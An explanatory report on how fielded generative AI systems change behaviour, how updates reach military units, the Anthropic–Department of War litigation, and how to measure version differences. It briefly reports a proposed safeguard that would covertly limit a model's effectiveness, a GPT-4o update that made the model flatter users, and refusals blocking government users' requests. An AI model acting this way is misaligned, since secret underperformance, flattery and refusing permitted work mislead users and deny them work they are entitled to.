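# Notifying operators and commanders about behaviour changes in fielded generative AI systems

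## What can change in a fielded AI system

A generative AI system is software that produces text, images or computer code in reply to a request. Its core is a model, a very large mathematical function whose numbers come from training on human writing and other data. A *fielded system* is one that its intended users rely on for real work, rather than one still in development or testing. Such a system rarely stays as it was delivered. Suppliers train new models, engineers rewrite the standing instructions, and safety filters get stricter or looser. Any of these can cause a *behaviour change*, which is a difference in what the system tends to output or do for the same task and input. A behaviour change that reaches users without notice is a *silent change*.

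The *operator* uses the system's output, or directs its actions, in daily work. The *commander* answers for decisions made with the system and sets the limits of its use. Neither usually deals with the company that trained the model, because an *integrator* (another company or a government office) builds the model into the product that operators see.

In a fictional brigade intelligence cell, a handful of analysts read patrol reports, drone observations and intercepted messages and tell the brigade commander what the enemy is probably doing. Each morning, an AI assistant condenses the night's reports into a page. The assistant has run on version A of a model for months when the integrator moves it to version B, which writes shorter summaries and so more often drops words like "unconfirmed". The screen looks the same, but the commander now reads that two tank companies are at the river crossing.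 Version A would usually have added that this rests on a single unconfirmed report.

Armed forces publish very little about how their AI systems change in service. Nearly all the evidence on how these changes happen comes from commercial suppliers and public tests, so applying it to brigades requires inference.

### Why the same request can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every candidate token a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

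$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole step. $T$ is a setting called temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first is drawn about 73% of the time at $T=1$ and about 88% of the time at $T=0.5$. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same request should give the same answer every time.

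In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Rounding caused the differences. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and a server that handles many users' requests together adds in a different order depending on how many there are. A tiny difference can decide between two almost equally likely tokens, and everything after that token may differ. When the researchers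 rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the fixed-order method took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

Customers can't always set the temperature to 0. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra model does not support custom temperature values.

If two analysts in the same cell use the system to summarise the same report, and only one summary contains the word "unconfirmed", that is not evidence that anyone changed the system. A behaviour change would be a shift in how often the word appears, and detecting one takes repeated runs and usually a statistical test.

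### What a version name covers

Training produces the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its scores. A version name can identify a set of weights in two ways. A *pinned version* stays the same until the customer chooses another. An *alias* is a name that the supplier can point to a newer version without the customer doing anything. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new model on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, and each time recommended other models for production use. In 2025, the *Models overview* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that aliases typically move within a week of a new release and advised customers to use specific versions in production.

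The main reason to pin a model version is that a newer version can be better overall but worse at some tasks. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that most measures had improved in the new version, but performance on some tasks might have declined, so customers could pin.

An alias and a pinned version can look the same, as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* points out. On Anthropic's own service, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version. More importantly, the document says that although the weights behind a pinned name stay fixed, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic tells customers who notice unexpected differences on a stable name that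 an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

Changes to a fielded model aren't always minor. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Both models kept their names. The fix was an improvement, but analysts who had learned to distrust either model's reading of drone photographs would have needed to know about it.

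### The layers around the model

Most of what shapes an answer lies outside the weights.

| Layer | Who can change it | Does the version name show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Supplier; integrator, by choosing another version | Yes for a pinned version, no for an alias |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) | Integrator; supplier in its own apps | No |
| Safety filters | Supplier; integrator, if it adds its own | No |
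| Routing between models | Supplier; integrator, where the supplier offers the choice | Not the name requested, though the reply may name the model that answered |
| Reasoning effort | Supplier sets a default; integrator or operator may override it | No |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever maintains the document store | No |
| Memory of earlier work | Operators, by using the system; integrator or supplier, by redesigning it | No |
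| Connected tools | Integrator; the owner of each tool | No |

A short addition to a system prompt can make an AI system perform worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line had caused no problems in weeks of internal testing. Two models later did 3% worse on one of a broader set of tests, and the company removed the line on April 20. Customers who used the same models through the programming interface (the API) saw no change. An integrator could add a similar line to the brigade's assistant because officers wanted shorter summaries. The summaries could then lose their caveats even though the assistant still ran on version A.

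Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers. Anthropic lowered the Claude Code default from high to medium on March 4 to cut delays and explained the change in a dialog inside the product. It reversed the change on April 7 after users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent.

Safety filters are usually separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and can block them. Suppliers retune them often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on August 7 that, in the company's own testing, cut biology-related interventions by about 85% under the same model name. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks review everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory. An analyst who asks for a plain summary could plausibly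 trigger a filter because a captured document in the folder discusses malware.

When a filter trips, the system may refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default and notify the user, but on the API the integrator has to turn this on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API reply then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker showing where one model handed over to another. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. Those replies have no handover marker, only the model's name and an entry in the usage record. Operators see this information only if the integrator chose to display it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which even professional testers found this awkward, because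 the switch was recorded in a separate log event and not in the response.

Suppliers have also considered safeguards that users would not notice. In a June 2026 blog post on reporting by Wired, the software developer Simon Willison described a policy in a technical document for Claude Fable 5 (Willison, 2026). Under the policy, the system would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

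Documents, memory and tools change most often, and the user's own organisation controls much of that change. If someone replaces the vehicle-recognition guide in the cell's document store, the assistant may name vehicles differently that same afternoon. Memory faults can also look like a decline in the model itself. From March 26 to April 10, a bug in Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour, and users complained to Anthropic about forgetfulness and odd choices of tool. Since October 30, 2026, developers using OpenAI's system for building agents have been able to replace the full list of tools during a session.

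### Fixed weights, very different results

The software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, run by the ARC Prize foundation, that a player has to work out without instructions. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that passes it each game screen and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. These scores compare two set-ups and don't show a change over time.

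The first harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed older parts of long sessions. The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but with both harnesses at maximum effort the gap is nearly as wide, 62.7% against 98.6%. Raising effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% on the first harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% on the second. An integrator therefore can't assume that a setting will have the same effect in one product as in another.

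OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and condensing old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's later result is better evidence because OpenAI has an interest in the higher number. Weaker evidence comes from forum users, who reported in *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* that models they had given extra training behaved differently through OpenAI's newer interface than through the older one. They suspected that only models with extra training were affected, but had not verified this.

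These games last for many moves, so a harness that does not retain earlier information is a severe handicap. Summarising one short report does not require that kind of memory, so the cell's morning page would probably be affected much less. Tracking an enemy unit across a week of reports is more like playing the games.

### Updates, faults, drift and changed inputs

The move from version A to version B is a deliberate update. It has a date and an owner who can announce it beforehand.

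Faults can change a fielded system's behaviour, and nobody can announce them beforehand. In August and September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers, and at the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the share on Google's cloud service below 0.0004% of requests, but a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to have follow-ups sent there too. The fix reached Anthropic's own platform and Google's by September 16 and Amazon's by September 18. Two headquarters using the same model through different clouds could therefore have received answers of quite different quality that September.

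*Drift* is a gradual fall in performance or shift in behaviour, and the term is useful only if the speaker says what changed. Pinned weights don't drift, but the filters and prompts around them can as small adjustments accumulate. More often, the inputs drift. For example, the enemy renames its units or fields a drone that isn't in the training data, and the assistant's summaries slowly get worse although no engineer has changed the system.

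Users also change their own inputs abruptly, often without noticing. For example, a new analyst might paste in ten reports at once where her predecessor pasted one, and the summaries lose detail. To the commander, this looks just like a change in the system's behaviour, but the cause is the different input.

### What operators and commanders need to know

For much ordinary software, a list of code changes is a good guide to what will behave differently. If a programmer changes the routine that formats dates, a colleague can read the change, find what depends on it, and say with fair confidence that the map display is unaffected. Retraining a model shifts weights throughout, and no one can read the difference between two sets of weights and conclude that version B will drop the word "unconfirmed". Even a change written in plain English can have effects that are hard to predict from reading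 it, as the 100-word limit in Claude Code showed. Changes can also interact. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that changes in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which had each looked beneficial, may together have made the model flatter its users. An accurate account of a model's new behaviour therefore has to come from observing the system on real tasks.

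The analyst in the cell needs to know how a change affects her own work. For example, she needs to know that the summaries have left out doubts about sources more often since Tuesday morning, that she should open the original report before passing on any claim about enemy armour, and whom to call if she sees something worse. It matters little to her whether the cause was new weights or a new prompt, unless that affects what she should do.

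The commander needs to know the consequences of the change more than its details. He approved the assistant for the morning summary because of how version A performed, so someone has to tell him whether that approval still makes sense, what testing supports the answer, and whether he can go back to A. If the brigade shifted a company on Wednesday because of a flat statement about tanks at the crossing, he also needs to know that version B wrote the statement and whether anyone has since checked it against the original report.

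## How a new model reaches military users

Version B passes through several organisations before an analyst in the brigade cell reads her first summary from it. People at each one learn something about the new model that she could use, but that knowledge can be lost at each handover. The most detailed public account of this path in the United States comes from a lawsuit Anthropic brought against the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) after the department declared the company a supply chain risk in early 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Claude models get onto the department's systems. It covers only one supplier and was not meant to show where knowledge gets lost, so most of what follows on that point is inference.

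### From the developer to the unit

The developer's engineers know what they changed in training and how the new model did on their own tests, but they know much less about the people who will use it. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a main defence contractor, it can't see the prompts that military users write. Nobody at the company could know that one brigade depends on the word "unconfirmed" unless someone told them. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, so the public documentation for a new commercial Claude model may not apply to the military version.

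A cloud provider then loads the model onto its servers. Its engineers know exactly which weights are running and what software surrounds them, but a headquarters that knows only the model's name lacks this information. These details can matter a good deal, because the 2025 faults in Claude affected customers of different clouds to very different degrees.

Security officials decide whether the service may handle the department's data. Cloud services for the US government go through an approval programme called FedRAMP, and the department adds its own Impact Levels, which depend on how sensitive the data is. In June 2025, Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data. Such an approval shows that the service meets a standard for protecting information, so a commander can't infer from it that version B still marks doubtful sources.

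Government testing comes closest to what the operator needs. According to the Northern District of California order, cloud providers and the department evaluate each new Claude model before anyone approves it for operational use. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with model baselines and human answers. Lin doesn't specify whether the baselines include the version already in service. If they do, and if the prompts include a patrol report with a single unconfirmed sighting, a tester could notice the missing caveats before the brigade receives version B. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests. The testers can therefore report findings to Anthropic, but Lin mentions no way for those findings to reach the units.

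The integrator combines the model with instructions, documents and tools, and the resulting system may behave quite differently from the model that the testers saw. For example, an engineer might find that version B's summaries are too short and add a line to the system prompt to lengthen them. He would have learned something important about the change, but might record it only in a code comment. There can be several companies between him and the model's developer, because defence contractors build Claude into their own products to varying degrees.

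Many military users reach a model through a shared platform. The department's largest is GenAI.mil, which by April 2026 had 1.3 million active users out of up to 3 million people with access, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Users had also built more than 100,000 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Building an agent takes hardly any coding experience, because users can describe what they want in ordinary language. Anyone who builds one is in effect a small integrator. If the platform moves an agent to a new model, the platform's staff know about the change, but perhaps only the agent's author knows what it was supposed to do, and the author may have moved to another post.

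The update reaches the unit last, though its people know best which mistakes are dangerous. The brigade's analysts could say that omitting the word "unconfirmed" is worse than writing a clumsy sentence. But they may see only a new name in a menu, or nothing at all if the assistant is built into another product.

### Isolated networks and connected services

Where the model runs determines how much can change without anyone in the armed forces acting. On the department's national security systems, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model after deployment, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. The model can't be patched like ordinary software, so changing its weights requires someone to replace it with a newly trained model. That person works for the government or one of its contractors and knows the date, so someone on the customer's side can always announce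 the change.

Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block or alter an answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Claude Gov's answers should therefore stay the same when Anthropic loosens a commercial filter, as it did with its biology safeguards in August 2026.

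Parts of an assistant can still change on an isolated network. The integrator can rewrite the system prompt, and the brigade can replace its vehicle-recognition guide. Isolation also delays repairs and warnings about faults. If commercial customers discover that a model misreads dates, analysts on a closed network may keep trusting its dates until someone passes on the warning.

GenAI.mil is closer to an ordinary online service. Google gives the military its commercial cloud, kept separate by software, while other suppliers use physically separate data centres. Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public sector business, told Nextgov that this lets the company get its commercial software approved faster than competitors can. Fixes presumably arrive faster too, and changes to filters, routing and other layers around the model might as well, without anyone in the unit installing anything. This is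 a guess based on how commercial services work, because Dahut did not explain how Google handles such changes for military customers.

A government agency can also end up with the wrong kind of product. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial model of Claude instead of a Claude Gov model, and the system refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. She does not attribute the refusals to an update, so they aren't an example of a behaviour change. But they show that "we use Claude" is too vague for anyone who has to predict what the system will refuse, and that a notice about one version could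 easily mislead people who have the other.

### The 30-day target

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders and commanders an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also wanted rapid model updates "across all echelons", which includes brigade cells as well as the Pentagon.

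The security approval, the government's tests and the integrator's work all have to fit within those 30 days. Hegseth wants to shorten all three. He wants offices to accept each other's authorisations to operate, which are permissions to run a system on a network, without repeating the whole review. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He also wants programme managers to demand modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. That makes swapping a model faster, but the engineers who know why the old system prompt was written as it was may not be involved.

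He calls for eliminating "blockers" to a list of things that includes test and evaluation, which could mean removing whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing itself among the obstacles. An office under pressure to meet the 30-day deadline could use the second reading to justify a shorter test.

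Hegseth's memo has detailed plans for sending information up to headquarters and to developers. The AI office must measure how fast models are deployed, how much they are used and how they affect missions, and developers must gather operators' feedback "within days not years". The memo does not require anyone to tell operators what a new model does differently. An office could therefore meet every target in the memo and still leave the analyst to discover version B through its mistakes.

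GenAI.mil's record gives some idea of how realistic the 30-day target is. The platform launched on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government, and the department later announced plans to add models from OpenAI and xAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached commercial customers in February 2026 and GenAI.mil in April. Dahut said that the military was "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers". That may well be fast for a government, but 56 days is nearly twice the target. Military users had already worked with a preview version for several weeks, so the delay was shorter if a preview counts as "deployed", a term Hegseth doesn't define. ChatGPT Mil joined the platform in August 2026, but its name doesn't identify a model version, so the delay can't be calculated from that date alone.

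Meeting the target would give operators newer models, but they would have to adapt to just as many changes, with less time for anyone to find out beforehand what those changes are. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias moved to a new model about every seven weeks between June and November 2026, which is a crude guide to how often a military platform might update. If a platform took every new version 56 days after release, its users would always be at least one version behind. If it took each one after 30 days, they would have the newest model for about three weeks out of every seven. In both cases, they would get a different model about every seven weeks.

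### Staying current or keeping a tested version

Hegseth argues for staying current because he sees military AI as a race. In his view, the newest models are smarter and more robust, an enemy who updates faster gains an advantage, and the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Updating also has more ordinary benefits, since a new version might read handwriting or a dialect that the old one garbled, or fix a known fault. A unit that skips four versions gets all the differences at once when it finally updates, and its analysts have to relearn the system in a single week.

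The first reason to pin the old version is that people already know how it behaves. The commander approved version A because of how it performed, his analysts have learned where it goes wrong, and the integrator wrote the prompts around its habits. This knowledge loses some of its value when the model changes. If version B is better on average but worse at keeping caveats, the brigade is worse off. Pinning also makes it easier to work out which model wrote the sentence the commander acted on after something has gone wrong.

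Pinning holds only the weights still, however, and a unit that keeps version A for two years also keeps its faults for two years.

I don't think the two sides disagree about very much once the task is specific.

A unit can use the new model to draft a leave roster on the day it arrives, because mistakes there do little harm and are easy to spot. For the morning intelligence summary, it seems better to keep version A until someone has tried version B on the brigade's own reports. A few weeks' delay does the cell little harm, whereas a missing caveat can send a company to the wrong crossing. Even if Hegseth is right that speed wins across the department as a whole, it may not be best for one cell in the middle of an operation.

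A unit can also run the old and new versions side by side for a while. The Gemini preview on GenAI.mil shows that the platform can offer a model before its full release, which would give users time to compare answers. However, a headquarters with its own small servers may not have enough computing power to run two models.

### What the Anthropic litigation shows about updates

The dispute between Anthropic and the department began over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation. Most of the litigation is about free speech, fair procedure and the wording of procurement law, though a smaller part is about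 who can change a model once soldiers depend on it.

In a memo dated March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the government's fear that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of drift, writing that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company.

Anthropic replied with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He said that deployed models are static and can't change or degrade on their own, that the company can't access them, and that any replacement has to pass the tests described above. His account calls for some caution because he works for one of the parties, but the government offered no evidence against it and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument.

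Lin accepted that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. She found nothing in the government's record to explain how the company could disable one, or why the department's tests would miss drift or hidden biases. By then the government had backed away from its claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Under her findings, drift could occur only in what surrounds the model, such as the reports it processes.

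The government had a better argument about the next model. In a later filing it said that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Keeping a deployed model static doesn't protect against this, because the alteration would already be in the weights at delivery. Lin pointed out that the department controls when it deploys any future model and tests each one first. She also observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection, so the worry wasn't specific to Anthropic. How reassuring the department's testing is depends on how good the tests are. Testers can only try the prompts they think of, so a model could pass every test and still handle one brigade's reports badly, without anyone at the supplier intending it.

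The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under a different law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On September 25, two of three judges upheld the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions in Claude had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. A dispute over its use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The law that Lin applied requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the law in the D.C. case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whatever the motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The majority had "no quarrel" with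 the California ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two rulings are easier to reconcile if one considers when the model changes. Lin's findings on static models concern the time after delivery, while the restrictions that troubled the majority are built in during training. Katsas said at the oral argument in May that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Fixed weights don't make the model predictable, but they do keep its behaviour from suddenly changing to that of a different model.

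Neither case was over by late November 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided on the request by November 20, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order of March 26, which temporarily blocked its measures against Anthropic. As of her August ruling, that appeal was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decided.

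The most useful fact for the brigade is that the department decides when a new Anthropic model goes into service, which the government did not contest. Some official therefore always knows a change is coming, so a notice is possible, but this isn't evidence that anyone sends one. Lin's order covers who tests a model and who can install it because those points were in dispute. It doesn't cover whether analysts hear about the test results, which wasn't in dispute.

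The order quotes some of the notices that agencies sent when they dropped Claude that spring. The General Services Administration, which runs an AI platform for other agencies, warned them that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Staff who received these messages knew that Claude was being removed, which is more than many users learn about a model change, but they had to work with its replacement to find out how it would behave.

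## Measuring what a new version does differently

Someone has to discover that version B drops caveats before anyone can warn the brigade's analysts. An evaluator who can still run both versions is best placed to do this, whether she works for the supplier, the integrator or a government test office. Changes are much harder to detect without the old version, which is a practical reason to keep version A available for a while after B arrives.

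Armed forces have published almost nothing about comparing versions. In late 2024, the US Department of Defense's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems with generative AI. It recommended putting test teams inside pilot projects, but did not discuss how to compare one version with the next. Existing methods come from academic and commercial research. The numbers for the fictional brigade are invented to show the arithmetic.

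The evaluator first collects tasks that resemble the real work, such as summarizing 1,000 past patrol reports, and writes down what a correct summary of each report must contain. She gives every report to both the old and new versions. Someone then grades the summaries without knowing which version wrote each one. Finally, the evaluator sorts the results by type of report and reads the cases where the two versions differ.

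If the integrator rewrote the system prompt for version B, she can isolate the effect of the new weights by running both models with the old prompt. But a notice to the analysts should be based on a comparison of the complete old and new systems, because that shows what they will experience.

### Counting flips

Suppose version A summarises 900 of the 1,000 reports correctly and version B 930. Those totals hide how many individual reports changed:

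| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 70 | 30 |

The 40 reports that A got right and B gets wrong are *negative flips*. The 70 that went the other way are positive flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{n_{\text{neg}}}{N}$$

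Here $n_{\text{neg}}$ is the number of negative flips and $N$ the number of cases. For the brigade the rate is 40/1,000, or 4%.

The *compatibility score* is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 860/900, or 95.6%. Compatibility can be low even when the negative flip rate is low. If A had been right on only 100 reports and B had got 40 of those wrong, the negative flip rate would still be 4%, but compatibility would be 60%. Much of what an analyst had learned about when to trust A would then no longer hold, and experiments with people working alongside AI suggest that this hurts their joint performance.

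The evaluator also needs to know whether B's higher total could be luck. The 890 reports on which the versions agree can't help, because they don't favour either one. If the versions were equally good, each of the 110 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(70-40)^2}{70+40} = \frac{900}{110} \approx 8.2$$

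If the two versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, and one of 8.2 or more about 0.4% of the time. So B is very probably better on average. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared only 90% with 93% would have weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap that large about 1.6% of the time.

McNemar's test does not measure whether the system's behaviour has changed. If 55 summaries had gone from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero despite the 110 changes.

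Even a trivial change can cause negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues trained the same image-recognition model twice, changing only the random starting numbers. Both copies were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early model, with a far more accurate one still gave a rate of about 3%.

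These were image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A language model's summary can be partly right, so the model's flip rate depends on what the grader counts as wrong. The brigade's evaluator might count a summary as wrong only if it omits a fact that could change a decision. A stricter grader who also penalised clumsy wording would get a different rate from the same summaries.

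### Luck and graders

Some flips would appear even if nothing had changed, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. If version A summarises a borderline report correctly 80% of the time and the evaluator runs it twice, the chance that the first summary is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. With 100 such reports, comparing A with itself would give about 16 negative flips. The evaluator should therefore make this comparison first, and treat only the negative flips in excess of that number as evidence about B.

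Repeated runs also help with single cases that matter. Suppose A keeps the word "unconfirmed" in 9 of 10 summaries of a report and B keeps it in 6 of 10. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten, so she needs more runs, or the same pattern across many reports, to conclude that B is worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool that repeats a test until the result is precise enough.

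The grader can also create false differences. Evaluators often use another language model to mark thousands of summaries. If someone updates that model between the test of A and the test of B, the scores may change for reasons unrelated to either version. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, that graders and test sets change over time, so scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable. To correct for a changed grader, evaluators can regrade A's answers with the grader used for B.

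Length is a particular problem for the brigade because version B writes shorter summaries. According to OpenAI, tests such as HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against a checklist, can reward longer answers because they have more chances to match an item. The company therefore adjusts scores for length, which can change which version scores higher. Before adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 on HealthBench, while its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were about a quarter shorter, scored 55.6. After adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, 57.0 to 56.5. The brigade's evaluator should decide how much weight to give brevity before she sees the scores, or she may choose the adjustment that produces the result she expected.

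Even a careful supplier can publish incorrect figures. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra report on September 3, then corrected the model's HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had set up the test incorrectly.

### How a better average can hide harm

The brigade's 40 negative flips would matter little if they were scattered at random. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 reports rest on a single unconfirmed source, and that most of the flips are among them:

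| Kind of report | Reports | A right | B right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single unconfirmed source | 100 | 90 | 62 | 30 | 2 | 66.7% |
| All others | 900 | 810 | 868 | 10 | 68 | 98.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 930 | 40 | 70 | 95.6% |

B is clearly better on ordinary reports. But it fails on more than a third of reports with a single unconfirmed source, while A failed on one in ten. The overall figure improves only because such reports are a small part of the set.

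That proportion won't stay the same. Early in an attack, half the reports reaching the cell might be unconfirmed. Version A would still be right 90% of the time, but B would fall to about 79%. With these numbers, B is worse overall when unconfirmed reports make up more than about 19% of the total. A commander told only that accuracy had risen from 90% to 93% would rely on B most when many reports were unconfirmed and its accuracy was lowest.

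Splitting results makes false alarms more likely. If the evaluator divides the reports into 20 categories and tests each one at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. She can avoid most false alarms by naming the categories that matter before she looks at the results, and by confirming any surprise on fresh reports. The analysts should help choose the categories.

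Software can suggest categories that nobody thought of. *BehaviorBox* (2025) groups similar pieces of text and looks for groups where one language model does better than another. It found differences in formatting, specialist language and sentence structure that overall scores often hide. The number of differences was not related to the gap between the models' overall scores, so two versions with nearly equal averages may still differ in many ways.

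*ELODI* (2022) found that negative flips in image classifiers typically included mistakes that the new model made with high confidence, which suggests that they aren't mostly borderline cases the old version got right by luck. If language models behave similarly, B's confident tone won't help an analyst spot the summaries that have become worse, so someone has to read the flipped cases. Reading all 110 takes a day or two, and it's how the evaluator would notice that 30 of the failures are missing the same word.

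### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known comparison of two versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. On the task of judging whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

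Critics objected that the study had tested only primes. A model that cannot tell primes from composites (numbers that are not prime) would score 100% on such a test if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "composite". A change in its usual answer could therefore look like a lost ability. The objection does not apply to the version of the study with the figures above, which used 500 primes and 500 composites.

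The critics' wider point about habits and abilities still has some merit. By June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite, which is enough to score about 50% on a set that is half composite. Chen and colleagues had asked both versions to think step by step. The March version did so and wrote 638 characters per answer on average, while the June version wrote about 4, the length of "[No]". When they dropped the request for steps, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. So most of the 33-point fall came from the June version's failure to write out its reasoning when asked. The test can't show whether the June version would have done well if it had written out its reasoning.

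GPT-4 had become worse for anyone who relied on it to check numbers, whatever the cause, but the cause affects what the user should do about it. If the model has lost a habit, a differently worded prompt might bring it back. If it has lost an ability, the user needs another model. An evaluator can begin to tell which has happened by trying several wordings on both versions. If some wording restores version B's caveats, the integrator may be able to fix the problem the same day by changing the prompt.

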